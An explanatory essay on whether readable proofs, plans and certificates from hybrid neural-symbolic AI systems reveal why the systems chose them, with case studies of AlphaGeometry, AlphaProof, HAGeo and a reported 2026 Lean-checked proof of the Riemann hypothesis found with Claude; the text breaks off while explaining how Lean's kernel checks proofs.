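# Whether readable proofs and plans from hybrid AI systems make their reasoning auditable

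## What hybrid systems produce and what an audit would ask

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI system combines a neural network with explicit symbolic machinery, such as a proof checker, logic solver, planner or program interpreter. The network learns from data and can handle images, ordinary language and missing information, while the symbolic part applies fixed rules to fixed symbols. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the two as complementary, because symbolic reasoning is sound but breaks down when information is incomplete, while neural networks learn well but often lack reasoning that a person could inspect. Language models that call a theorem prover or solver as a tool are also hybrid systems. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, regard such tools as already central to the strongest current models.

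A purely neural system returns an answer, perhaps with text about it. A hybrid system often returns a proof, a plan or a program, which a person can read line by line and a computer can check. Sometimes this output records how the system reached its answer, but often it is only evidence that the answer meets a formal test. The difference matters to an auditor, who has to find out both whether a decision was sound and why the system made it.

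### Proposer and checker

In many hybrid systems, a neural proposer suggests a candidate, such as the next step of a proof, a plan, or a translation of a sentence into logic. A symbolic checker then accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. If the checker rejects it, the proposer tries again until a candidate passes or time runs out. The system's search policy is the set of learned preferences that determine which candidates it tries first.

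Such a system can be built so that people need to trust only the checker, not the AI that generates the results and proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a patent-analysis system of this kind, in which an independent verifier runs the AI's proofs through the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The kernel is the small program that does the checking, and it has about 5,000 lines of code.

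Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, sketch a design for drug factories. When something goes wrong, such as the contamination of a raw material, regulations require a fixed series of steps, including grading the severity of the incident. A formal model of the process determines when the grading is due. A language model then reads the incident report, the relevant operating procedures and figures on past cases, and grades the incident minor, major or critical. A checking layer confirms that the answer is one of these three grades and that "critical" triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. If either check fails, the layer prompts the language model again and tells it which constraint it broke. The layer does not check whether the grade is right for the incident, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that a well-formed grade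 can be wrong.

### Certificates

A certificate is an output that lets anyone check a result without trusting whatever produced it. The idea is older than hybrid AI, and *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) traces its modern form to a bug in a software library maintained by the computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. The library included a test for whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They spent days finding the bug and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. They then extended the test so that when it answers "no", it also gives a small pattern inside the graph that makes such a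 drawing impossible.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) builds a general theory on this. One of its examples is the problem of colouring the points of a graph red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If this is possible, the colouring is the certificate. If it is impossible, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because colours that alternate around such a loop must clash where it closes. The user has to understand why the loop proves that no such colouring exists, but need not know how the program found it, or even that every uncolourable graph contains one.

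A certificate can be short enough to check in a few seconds. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a solver, mainly symbolic rather than neural, for questions about whether one equation implies another. For example, x ⋄ x = x does not imply x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and a counterexample needs only two elements, 0 and 1. Let a ⋄ b always equal a. Then 0 ⋄ 0 = 0 and 1 ⋄ 1 = 1, as required, but 0 ⋄ 1 = 0 while 1 ⋄ 0 = 1. The paper also gives the order in which the solver tries its methods, starting with small tables of this kind, but a reader could not work out that order from the counterexample.

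### Execution records, decision rules and faithfulness

An execution record is a log of the steps a program actually carried out. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis, according to Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's 2026 review, *Symbols and Neurons*. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a hybrid system in which a neural model lists the objects in a picture and their properties, and a program uses the list to compute the answer to a question. One answer, "rubber", was wrong, and the list showed that the error arose when the model recorded a green cylinder as rubber. The list did not show why the model had done so, which the paper attributes to the material being hard to make out.

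Certificates and execution records can look alike. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) prints a path of seven named states through a financial compliance workflow, from regulatory reporting to a regulatory check. This path is a certificate, which proves that the workflow can get from the first state to the last even if no actual case has ever taken that route.

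A decision rule is a readable program or rule that itself makes the decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes. The rules are the whole model, so there is no further model to explain. According to Rudin, the model is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

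An explanation is faithful when it matches the computation that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Rudin illustrates the difference with a prediction tool that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, someone could write a rule based on race that reproduces most of the tool's predictions. The rule would summarize those predictions fairly accurately but misdescribe how the tool computes them. Researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process, so they have to test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary across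 tasks and models.

### Four audit questions

Rombach and colleagues split what an auditor needs to know into three parts. Why did this step happen at this point? What evidence did the AI consider, and how did it reach its judgment? Were the formal constraints satisfied? They add that no single technique answers all three. Their split already keeps the passing of a test apart from the making of a judgment. For proofs, plans and programs in general, two more things need asking, whether the symbols mean what readers take them to mean and whether anyone can follow the result, while the questions about steps and judgments can be merged. That gives four audit questions:

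- Validity: is the result correct as formally stated?
- Meaning: do the statement and symbols mean what readers think?
- Readability: can a person follow it?
- Selection: does it show why the system arrived at this result?

Checkers test validity. They can have bugs too, but a checker is usually far simpler than the program it checks. Alkassar and colleagues report that a published checker for one graph problem had left out one of its tests, and they then proved that a corrected version was right.

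Meaning is harder to check because it depends on formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language (called autoformalisation when an AI does it). McConnell and colleagues give the example of a checker for sorting programs that confirms only that the output list is in order. It would pass a program that threw away half the entries, because the formal test, though valid, leaves out part of what its writer meant. *Colombo* (2026), which describes an automated research system, therefore treats checking meaning as a separate job. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a further review compares each formal statement with the claim it is supposed to establish, including the claim's assumptions and the range of cases it covers. In systems that read images, the network may also attach an unintended meaning to a symbol.

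A certificate can be checkable without helping anyone understand the result. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on AI and pure mathematics, argues that readers can have every reason to trust the certificate for a large machine-made proof and still lack a clear explanation of why the theorem holds. This is partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once, about seven by an old estimate that Rudin cites.

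Selection is the question that readable output most often appears to answer and does not.

### Two delivery plans and one certificate

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, a van leaves a depot at 9:00 with parcels for a clinic, a school and a bakery. The clinic and the school need their parcels by 10:00, and the bakery needs its parcel by 11:00. The drive from the depot takes 30 minutes to the clinic or the school and 40 to the bakery. The drive takes 20 minutes between the clinic and the school, 30 between the school and the bakery, and 40 between the clinic and the bakery. Only two of the six possible orders meet every deadline.

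| Plan | Clinic | School | Bakery | Driving time | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic first | 9:30 | 9:50 | 10:20 | 80 min | 0.62 |
| School first | 9:50 | 9:30 | 10:30 | 90 min | 0.38 |

The checker accepts both plans. The system issues the higher-scoring one, which goes to the clinic first. It provides the plan's timetable but doesn't explain either score. The timetable is a certificate, since anyone with the driving times and deadlines can confirm it.

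Suppose the network has learned to favour short routes. It gives a plan 0.049 points for every minute saved, so the clinic-first plan leads by 0.49 points. The usual formula for turning a lead into a share, 1/(1 + e^(−0.49)), gives 0.62.

A different network could ignore driving time and instead add 0.49 points to any plan whose first stop is in the north of the town, because most deliveries in its training data happened to start there. The clinic is in the north and the school is in the south, so the scores would again be 0.62 and 0.38. The plan and timetable would also be the same, and the checker would still accept the plan. An auditor who suspects the company of serving one side of town first would therefore have identical documents in both cases, even with the scores attached.

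The networks give different results on another day, when the plan that is ten minutes shorter starts in the south. The short-route network scores that plan 0.62, while the north-first network scores it 0.38 and selects the longer route. If both plans meet the deadlines, the checker passes either one, because no rule forbids a detour.

Let C(s, o) be the checker's verdict on a statement s and an output o, where o includes any proof or timetable that comes with the answer. The search procedure is not an input to C. If procedures P and Q return the same output for s, then C(s, P(s)) = C(s, Q(s)), and anything else computed from the statement and the output is also the same. An auditor therefore cannot use the certificate to tell which procedure produced it.

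McConnell and colleagues list this property among the advantages of certifying algorithms. The program's source code can stay secret. If someone has tampered with the program and the output still passes the check, the user has a correct result and neither notices nor cares about the tampering. That is enough for a user who wants a correct answer, but it does little for someone asking why the van goes north first.

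Researchers already apply similar reasoning to explanations of neural networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about a network if randomising the network's weights leaves the explanation the same. Swapping the delivery networks is a milder version of that test, and it doesn't change the timetable.

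The output can still provide some evidence about the search. A coin toss would have picked the clinic-first plan half the time, and either network picks it every time, so seeing that plan doubles the odds that a network chose it rather than a coin. It doesn't change the odds between the two networks. To tell them apart, an auditor needs more cases, like the day with the southern start, or access to the inside of the system.

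Testing more cases may not be enough either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks on one task until all were 100% accurate, then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer in each. Ten networks used two units, nineteen used three and one used four. They also constructed a pair of networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a given delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside identified the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. These results count against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

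### Where the argument does not reach

None of this applies where the readable object is the computation itself. If someone replaced Rudin's three rules with three others, the auditor's document would change too, because those rules are what the system runs. An execution record has the same advantage for the steps it covers. Rombach and colleagues call the symbolic trace of a process faithful by construction, in contrast to a language model's written rationale, which may be a reconstruction after the fact. But this advantage is limited to the symbolic part of the system. Rudin's argument is for models that are readable from input to output, so it does not extend to a readable rule that takes its inputs from an unreadable network.

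The argument also matters less where only one answer is possible. If the clinic's deadline were 9:45, the school-first plan would fail and only the clinic-first plan would satisfy the rules. That would fully explain the choice of plan, and the network's preferences would affect only how quickly the system found it. The timetable alone doesn't show that no other plan works, so someone would have to rule out the other five orders separately. Mathematics is often in between. A precisely stated conjecture can't be both true and false, so a proof leaves only one possible verdict, but a theorem usually has many proofs, and the question of why the system found this one remains open.

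### Interpretable by design, or only in part

In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) hold that symbolic parts can make AI systems inherently auditable. They rate five families of hybrid design. The family in which a symbolic prover produces the final output gets high marks for both verification and traceability because, they say, every step of a formal proof is explicit and valid. In the same passage, they call the network that guides the prover a black box. They define traceability as requiring the precise causal chain that led to a decision, but a valid proof does not supply that chain. It shows why the theorem is true, which may not be why the system took those steps. They come closer to this distinction when they discuss software that restricts a language model's output to a set grammar, observing that one knows the constraints held but not why the model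 made its particular choices.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) makes a better argument for the same side. Yang also regards symbolic representations as human-understandable by construction, but requires that the later computation depend on them. In a customer-service system, for example, the refund amount could be a checkpoint that a person can read and change before any money moves, with the change carrying through to the result. This gives a faithful account of everything after the checkpoint. Yang concedes that the neural scoring inside each step stays opaque in an existing system of this type.

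Marra and colleagues accept the phrase "interpretable by design" only if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. A person can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct the wrong ones. They say this trace faithfully describes the symbolic reasoning but does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols. For that they point to other methods, including tracing the circuits inside the network. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on machine proof, is stricter about certificates, arguing that a certificate compels people to accept that a result is valid but "induces agreement about nothing else".

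Guo and colleagues and Yang disagree less about the facts than their slogans suggest, since both grant that the network remains opaque. They disagree about how much an audit misses as a result, which depends on how much the rules leave for the network to decide. In the delivery example, the rules left it two plans to choose between, but a timetable for a thousand vans could leave it millions.

Existing systems give some reason for caution about the optimistic view. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies published since 2013 into five classes of explainability, with 74 in the lowest class, 110 in the next, and seven in the top three combined. The grading is their own and most of the systems are now old. Still, the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice that claims of inherent interpretability should face the same tests of faithfulness as explanations added afterwards.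 Stan and colleagues, who reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, likewise ask researchers to report measures of faithfulness alongside accuracy.

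## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: olympiad proofs found by neural search

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils write proofs for six hard problems. Google DeepMind built two hybrid systems for such problems. AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, proves theorems of plane geometry. AlphaProof, which took part in a trial on the 2024 olympiad, writes proofs in Lean, mostly in algebra and number theory. In both, a neural network chooses what to try and fixed rules determine what counts as a proof. Their scores are no longer the best. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks for an AI system on that year's olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). But DeepMind described both of its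 designs in detail, so it is possible to tell which parts of a proof came from the network.

### Deduce, add a point, deduce again

AlphaGeometry takes in a problem written in a small formal language for geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a symbolic engine with a list of rules of the form "if X, then Y". It applies them to everything known about the diagram until they yield nothing new. It also writes equalities of angles, ratios or distances as linear equations and solves them together. From a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, it deduces that b = d. The rules and the algebra use each other's results, and the engine repeats both until neither adds anything, usually within seconds. Both are deterministic, so the same premises always give the same conclusions.

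The engine cannot add new points to a diagram. Many olympiad proofs need an auxiliary point, one that is not in the problem statement, and there is no limit to the points one might add. So when the engine gets stuck, a small language model proposes a construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine then deduces all it can from the enlarged diagram, and the process repeats if it gets stuck again. The system explores many such sequences in parallel. It keeps the 512 that the model scores highest, draws 32 suggestions for each, and continues for up to 16 rounds.

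The model learned to do this from synthetic theorems, without any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. When a proof relied on points that the theorem itself did not mention, the training data presented those points as auxiliary constructions. About 9 million of the 100 million training proofs contained at least one such construction. The model's preferences therefore reflect which constructions were useful in random diagrams, and nobody annotated those constructions with reasons.

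Once the engine reaches the goal, a traceback works back to the premises, looking for the smallest set of earlier facts that each step needs and dropping everything else. A pruning stage then reruns the engine with each combination of the added points removed, to check whether it still reaches the goal. The system returns the shortest proof from these trials, which may come from a rerun rather than the search that first succeeded. The result is a heavily edited execution record. The engine derived every step in it, but the record omits the unneeded deductions, the added points that didn't help, and all of the model's scores.

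### The line that came from the network

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a theorem from school geometry. In triangle ABC, AB equals AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot find a proof from the triangle alone, so the network adds the midpoint of BC. Written in school terms, the proof goes as follows.

| Line | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
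| 1 | AB = AC | The problem |
| 2 | Let D be the midpoint of BC | The network |
| 3 | BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line | The engine, from line 2 |
| 4 | Triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so angle ABD = angle ACD | The engine, from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Angle ABC = angle ACB | The engine, from lines 3 and 4 |

The right-hand column gives the reason for every line except line 2. A teacher would explain line 2 by pointing out that D cuts the triangle into two matching halves. The network may have chosen D because it picked up on that symmetry, or it may propose midpoints for most triangles because they were often useful in training. A reader can't tell which from the proof, because its five lines would be the same in both cases.

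The theorem can also be proved without this choice. In this triangle, D is also the foot of the perpendicular from A, and the point where the bisector of angle A meets BC. Defining D in either of these ways would have given the same point and a slightly different proof. The Greek geometer Pappus needed no extra point, because he compared the triangle with its own mirror image.

The reason for adding a particular point may have more to do with the engine than with geometry. One stage of training trains the model on all 100 million of the engine's proofs, most of which add no points. When Trinh and colleagues skipped this stage, the system solved 21 test problems instead of 25. They take this as a sign that a good strategy for adding points depends on the engine. A reader who knows only geometry could not infer such a reason from the proof.

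### Scores, long proofs and a wrong step

*Newclid* (2024), a paper on replacement software for AlphaGeometry, notes that the 30 items in the test set come from 27 distinct olympiad problems. Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, while the previous best program had solved 10 and the average human gold medallist would solve 25.9. The engine solved 14 without the network. Since AlphaGeometry runs the engine before the network proposes a point, more than half of its successful proofs contain nothing from the network. Fixed rules account for every step of those proofs, so the optimistic view of symbolic output is close to right for them, and the selection question applies only to the other 11.

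Some of AlphaGeometry's proofs are very long. Its proof for the third problem of the 2015 olympiad has 109 logical steps and three added points, according to DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024). The three solved problems that contestants found hardest also needed the longest proofs, but among the easier ones Trinh and colleagues found no link between length and difficulty. A simple template translates the formal steps directly into English.

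Readers who know the field found the proofs easy enough to follow. The coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for the solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems. Evan Chen, a coach and former gold medallist, praised the output as "verifiable and clean" because it uses angles and similar triangles as students do. Trinh and colleagues, however, say the system works with much lower-level tools than people use, which makes its proofs less readable.

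The traceback also showed that AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem than the formal version of the first problem of 2004 required. The problem defines a point O as the midpoint of side BC, and the formal version asks for a proof that another point, P, lies on the line BC. AlphaGeometry's proof never used the fact that O was the midpoint. In this case, the readable proof does explain which assumptions the conclusion depends on. But the original problem also requires P to lie between B and C, which the general theorem does not guarantee, so the proof is valid but misses part of the intended meaning.

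At least one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs contains an error, although Trinh and Luong write that a computer checked every olympiad solution. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the ninth step of the proof for the first problem of 2020 is wrong because it assumes, without proof, that three points lie on one line. They suspect a programming mistake and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

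This could happen because the same engine derives the steps and checks them. AlphaGeometry has no small, separate kernel like the one that checks Lean proofs. Someone found the error because the proof was readable enough to go through line by line, which is a practical reason to want readable output even where it reveals little about the search.

### Taking the network out

If the proof depended heavily on the network, the system should do badly without it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by keeping the engine but replacing the network with rules for adding points that earlier researchers had written by hand. For example, when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one rule extends AO beyond O by its own length. This version solved 18 problems with a comparable amount of computing. A version in which GPT-4 suggested the points solved 15.

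A few months later, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and tests by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30, and 14 of the 15 took under five seconds on a laptop. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 21 without a neural network. Adding it to the full AlphaGeometry system solved 27, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed.

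*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as purely algebraic and of limited interest to human readers. Sinha and colleagues accept that it gives no human-readable proof but argue that this alone is no reason to dismiss it. They are right when someone only wants to know whether a theorem holds.

Duan and colleagues built HAGeo, which produces readable proofs without a neural network. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for points with special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or the midpoint of a segment that lies on a circle. It adds one of these points at random in each of six rounds, then runs a symbolic engine of the same type as AlphaGeometry's. If that fails, it starts again with other points. The team also tested a version that added points entirely at random and assembled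 a larger, harder set of 409 problems.

| Source of the added points | Solved of 30 | Solved of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's network | 24 | 177 |
| Random choice | 25 | 204 |
| HAGeo's rules | 28 | 263 |

The table does not show that the network was worthless, because the systems it compares also differ in other ways. HAGeo and the random version share an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so it can get further in the 60 seconds allowed for each run. It can also work with one point under two names, which AlphaGeometry's engine cannot. For the 409 problems, Duan and colleagues also ran AlphaGeometry with a much narrower search, keeping 16 sequences instead of the original 512. Trinh and colleagues tested the network against hand-written rules on the same engine, and the network solved seven more problems.

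The last two rows of the table give the fairest comparison, because both systems use the same engine and, on the 409 problems, the same limit of 2,048 attempts. HAGeo's rules solved 59 more of those problems than random choice did. Among the 71 problems of medium difficulty, the rules solved 29 and random choice solved 13. So a good proposer greatly increases the number of problems a system solves within a given number of attempts. It doesn't have to be a neural network, though, and random choice is enough for most of the 30 olympiad problems.

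These experiments repeat, with real systems, the invented example of the two delivery networks. A network, a set of rules or a random draw can supply the extra point, and an auditor sees a proof of the same form in each case, though the point itself may well differ. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which pairs a larger language model with a symbolic solver, reports that its added points often differ from AlphaGeometry's and often lead to shorter proofs. The proposer therefore affects the argument a reader sees, but not whether the theorem is true.

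HAGeo also shows what a full answer to the selection question would look like. With a log of the run, an auditor could say that a point was a candidate because three lines cross there, and that a random draw then picked it from the list. No one can yet give an equally complete answer for a point that AlphaGeometry's network proposed.

### How AlphaProof chooses its next step

AlphaProof works in Lean, where a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof's state, which consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three billion parameters that takes this state as input. It produces a policy, which gives a probability to each tactic that might come next, and a value, which estimates how many steps the proof still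 needs.

A search program uses both to grow a tree, in which each node is a state and each branch is a tactic. Starting from the original statement, it moves down the tree by choosing at each state s the tactic a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

The terms have the following meanings.

- Q(s, a) measures how promising the tactic looks so far. If the search expects T more steps after looking down this branch, Q is γ^(T − 1), where γ is a fixed number below 1, so a shorter expected proof scores higher.
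- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic. The setting τ, called the temperature, evens out these probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already followed this tactic from this state, and Σ N(s, b) is the total for all tactics there. Together they favour branches that the search has neglected.
- c(s) sets how much weight the policy and the visit counts get compared with Q. It grows slowly as the search returns to the state.

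Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and that c and τ are both 1. The search has visited a state's branches nine times, trying proof by induction eight times and proof by contradiction once. The policy gives induction a probability of 0.7 and contradiction 0.3. The estimated number of remaining steps is five for induction and eight for contradiction. Induction scores 0.66 + 0.7 × 3/9, or about 0.89. Contradiction scores 0.48 + 0.3 × 3/2, or about 0.93, so the search tries it next, despite its higher step estimate and lower policy probability. If that visit doesn't change the estimate, contradiction drops to about 0.79 while induction rises to 0.90, and the search returns to induction.

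When the search reaches an unexplored state, the policy generates a batch of tactics and Lean runs each one. The program discards those that fail and, if several lead to the same state, keeps only one, preferring short commands that run quickly. The network then estimates the value of the new state, and the program uses this figure to update the estimates and visit counts along the path. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the formula uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which directs the search to the part that looks hardest.

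### Training on 80 million statements, and on one

AlphaProof's network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Most of its skill came from trial and error. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate roughly a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and the network learned only from the attempts that succeeded.

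The translations were often wrong. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator was right on the first try 60% of the time. Hubert and colleagues point out that a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, since AlphaProof can prove or disprove it as written. But this means AlphaProof's policy learned partly from problems that nobody had intended to pose.

AlphaProof goes through another round of training for the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then trains on the problem and its variants until it finds a proof. At the 2024 olympiad, this took two to three days for each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof,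 another model proposed 500 candidate answers, and for two of the problems AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry2, the successor to AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem, and DeepMind's total of 28 points out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

### What a stored search tree would explain

The finished proof is a certificate, a Lean file that contains the statement and the tactics that proved it. Hubert and colleagues ran it through Lean's standard checker as a last step. The file omits the abandoned branches, visit counts, value estimates, problem variants and rejected answers.

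If DeepMind kept the whole tree, with the numbers at each node as they stood at each visit, an auditor could use the formula to recompute every choice in the search. In the example above, the auditor would see that the search turned to contradiction on the tenth visit because it had tried that branch only once. The auditor would also see how close the alternatives were and which approaches the system abandoned. This record would be a faithful account of the search program, because the program used the formula to make each choice.

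The search tree would not show why the policy gave contradiction a probability of 0.3, or why the network expected eight more steps. A network with three billion parameters produces those figures, and after extra training on a single problem, they come from a version that exists only for that problem. An auditor would need that version too, preferably with the problem variants used to train it. If the program merged tactics during the search, some of the record would still be missing, and the tree might show a command only because it was shorter than the one the policy preferred.

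AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once that share the facts they discover, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). The successful search may therefore have depended on a fact found by another, so an auditor would need records of all the searches and the facts they shared, rather than of a single tree. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) also describes a much faster symbolic engine. These and other changes raised the system's success rate on 25 years of olympiad geometry from 54% to 84%, as Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* reported.

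Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that anyone judging an AI contribution to research mathematics should look at the whole workflow, including the software versions, the intermediate results and what people did along the way. They treat rechecking the finished proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and working out the mathematical argument independently as three separate tasks. AlphaProof's Lean file is enough to recheck the proof, and it gives a patient reader a good start on working out the argument. Rerunning the search would require the network, the problem variants and several days of computing.

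### Human proofs also hide how people found them

Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts either. A textbook proof can include the step "let D be the midpoint of BC" without explaining how the author chose that point, and olympiad judges don't deduct marks for this. If we accept this from a person, it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine.

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which covers how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, which covers how they defend it. The terms are usually associated with Hans Reichenbach, who used them in 1938, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the distinction to the nineteenth century, when the view spread that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which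 we cannot trace the origin". Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line, and Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, denies that the two contexts can be cleanly separated.

An auditor who wants to know only whether a theorem is true has no more reason to examine AlphaGeometry's network than a human contestant's state of mind. A proof establishes the theorem equally well whether its key point came from a random draw or a brilliant idea, and HAGeo's results include many proofs that relied on random draws.

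The distinction between discovery and justification is weaker as a reason not to examine how these systems find proofs. Whewell thought that nobody could trace a happy thought to its source, but a computer can log every random draw HAGeo makes and every choice in AlphaProof's search tree. Reichenbach left the study of discovery to psychology and other empirical sciences. For a neural network, the equivalent would be experiments on its behaviour and internal workings.

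People can also be asked why they chose a step. A student who says she chose the midpoint because the figure was symmetrical may be misremembering, but her answer can be tested by seeing whether she tries something similar on the next symmetrical figure. AlphaGeometry's network cannot produce even an unreliable explanation, because its vocabulary of 757 words is only for writing geometry problems and proofs.

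The comparison fails altogether when a system has to choose between valid outputs that affect people differently. It makes no difference to anyone which of two correct proofs a prover finds. In the delivery example, the timetable shows that the route is allowed, but the company also has to justify serving the clinic before the school, and that justification includes the reason the system chose that order.

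## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026: checked before it was understood

An olympiad coach could read and mark AlphaGeometry's proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and it came with about 17 million lines of Lean code. By the end of the next day, several independent programs had checked the whole proof, but no one, including Alpöge, fully understood it.

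The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A theorem of 1896 estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the true count varies above and below that estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026) explains how Bernhard Riemann linked the size of this error to the zeta function, which takes in a complex number (a point on a flat map) and returns another. The error depends on the function's zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the first coordinate is ½. Computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros.

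### What Alpöge released

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files of Lean code. The files came with a four-page note but no written proof. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

According to Binayak Dasgupta's summary of the note in the Hindustan Times (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Alpöge said that Claude then "far outpaced me". Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the primes up to x, it suggested about √x lifts. Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude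 had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The note includes a rough timeline that begins on 6 October, but Claude reconstructed it afterwards, so it is not an execution record.

Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives this length as Alpöge's reason for releasing only code. *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* (WIRED Japan, 2026) reports that he later called the number a joke and said he finds absurdly large numbers funny. He was serious, however, when he said that the code "is full of garbage" even though it compiles.

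### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats every statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. The kernel, Lean's small checking program, can confirm this by checking that a is the kind of object f accepts. The check doesn't depend on what A and B are about, or on why anyone thought of combining f with a.

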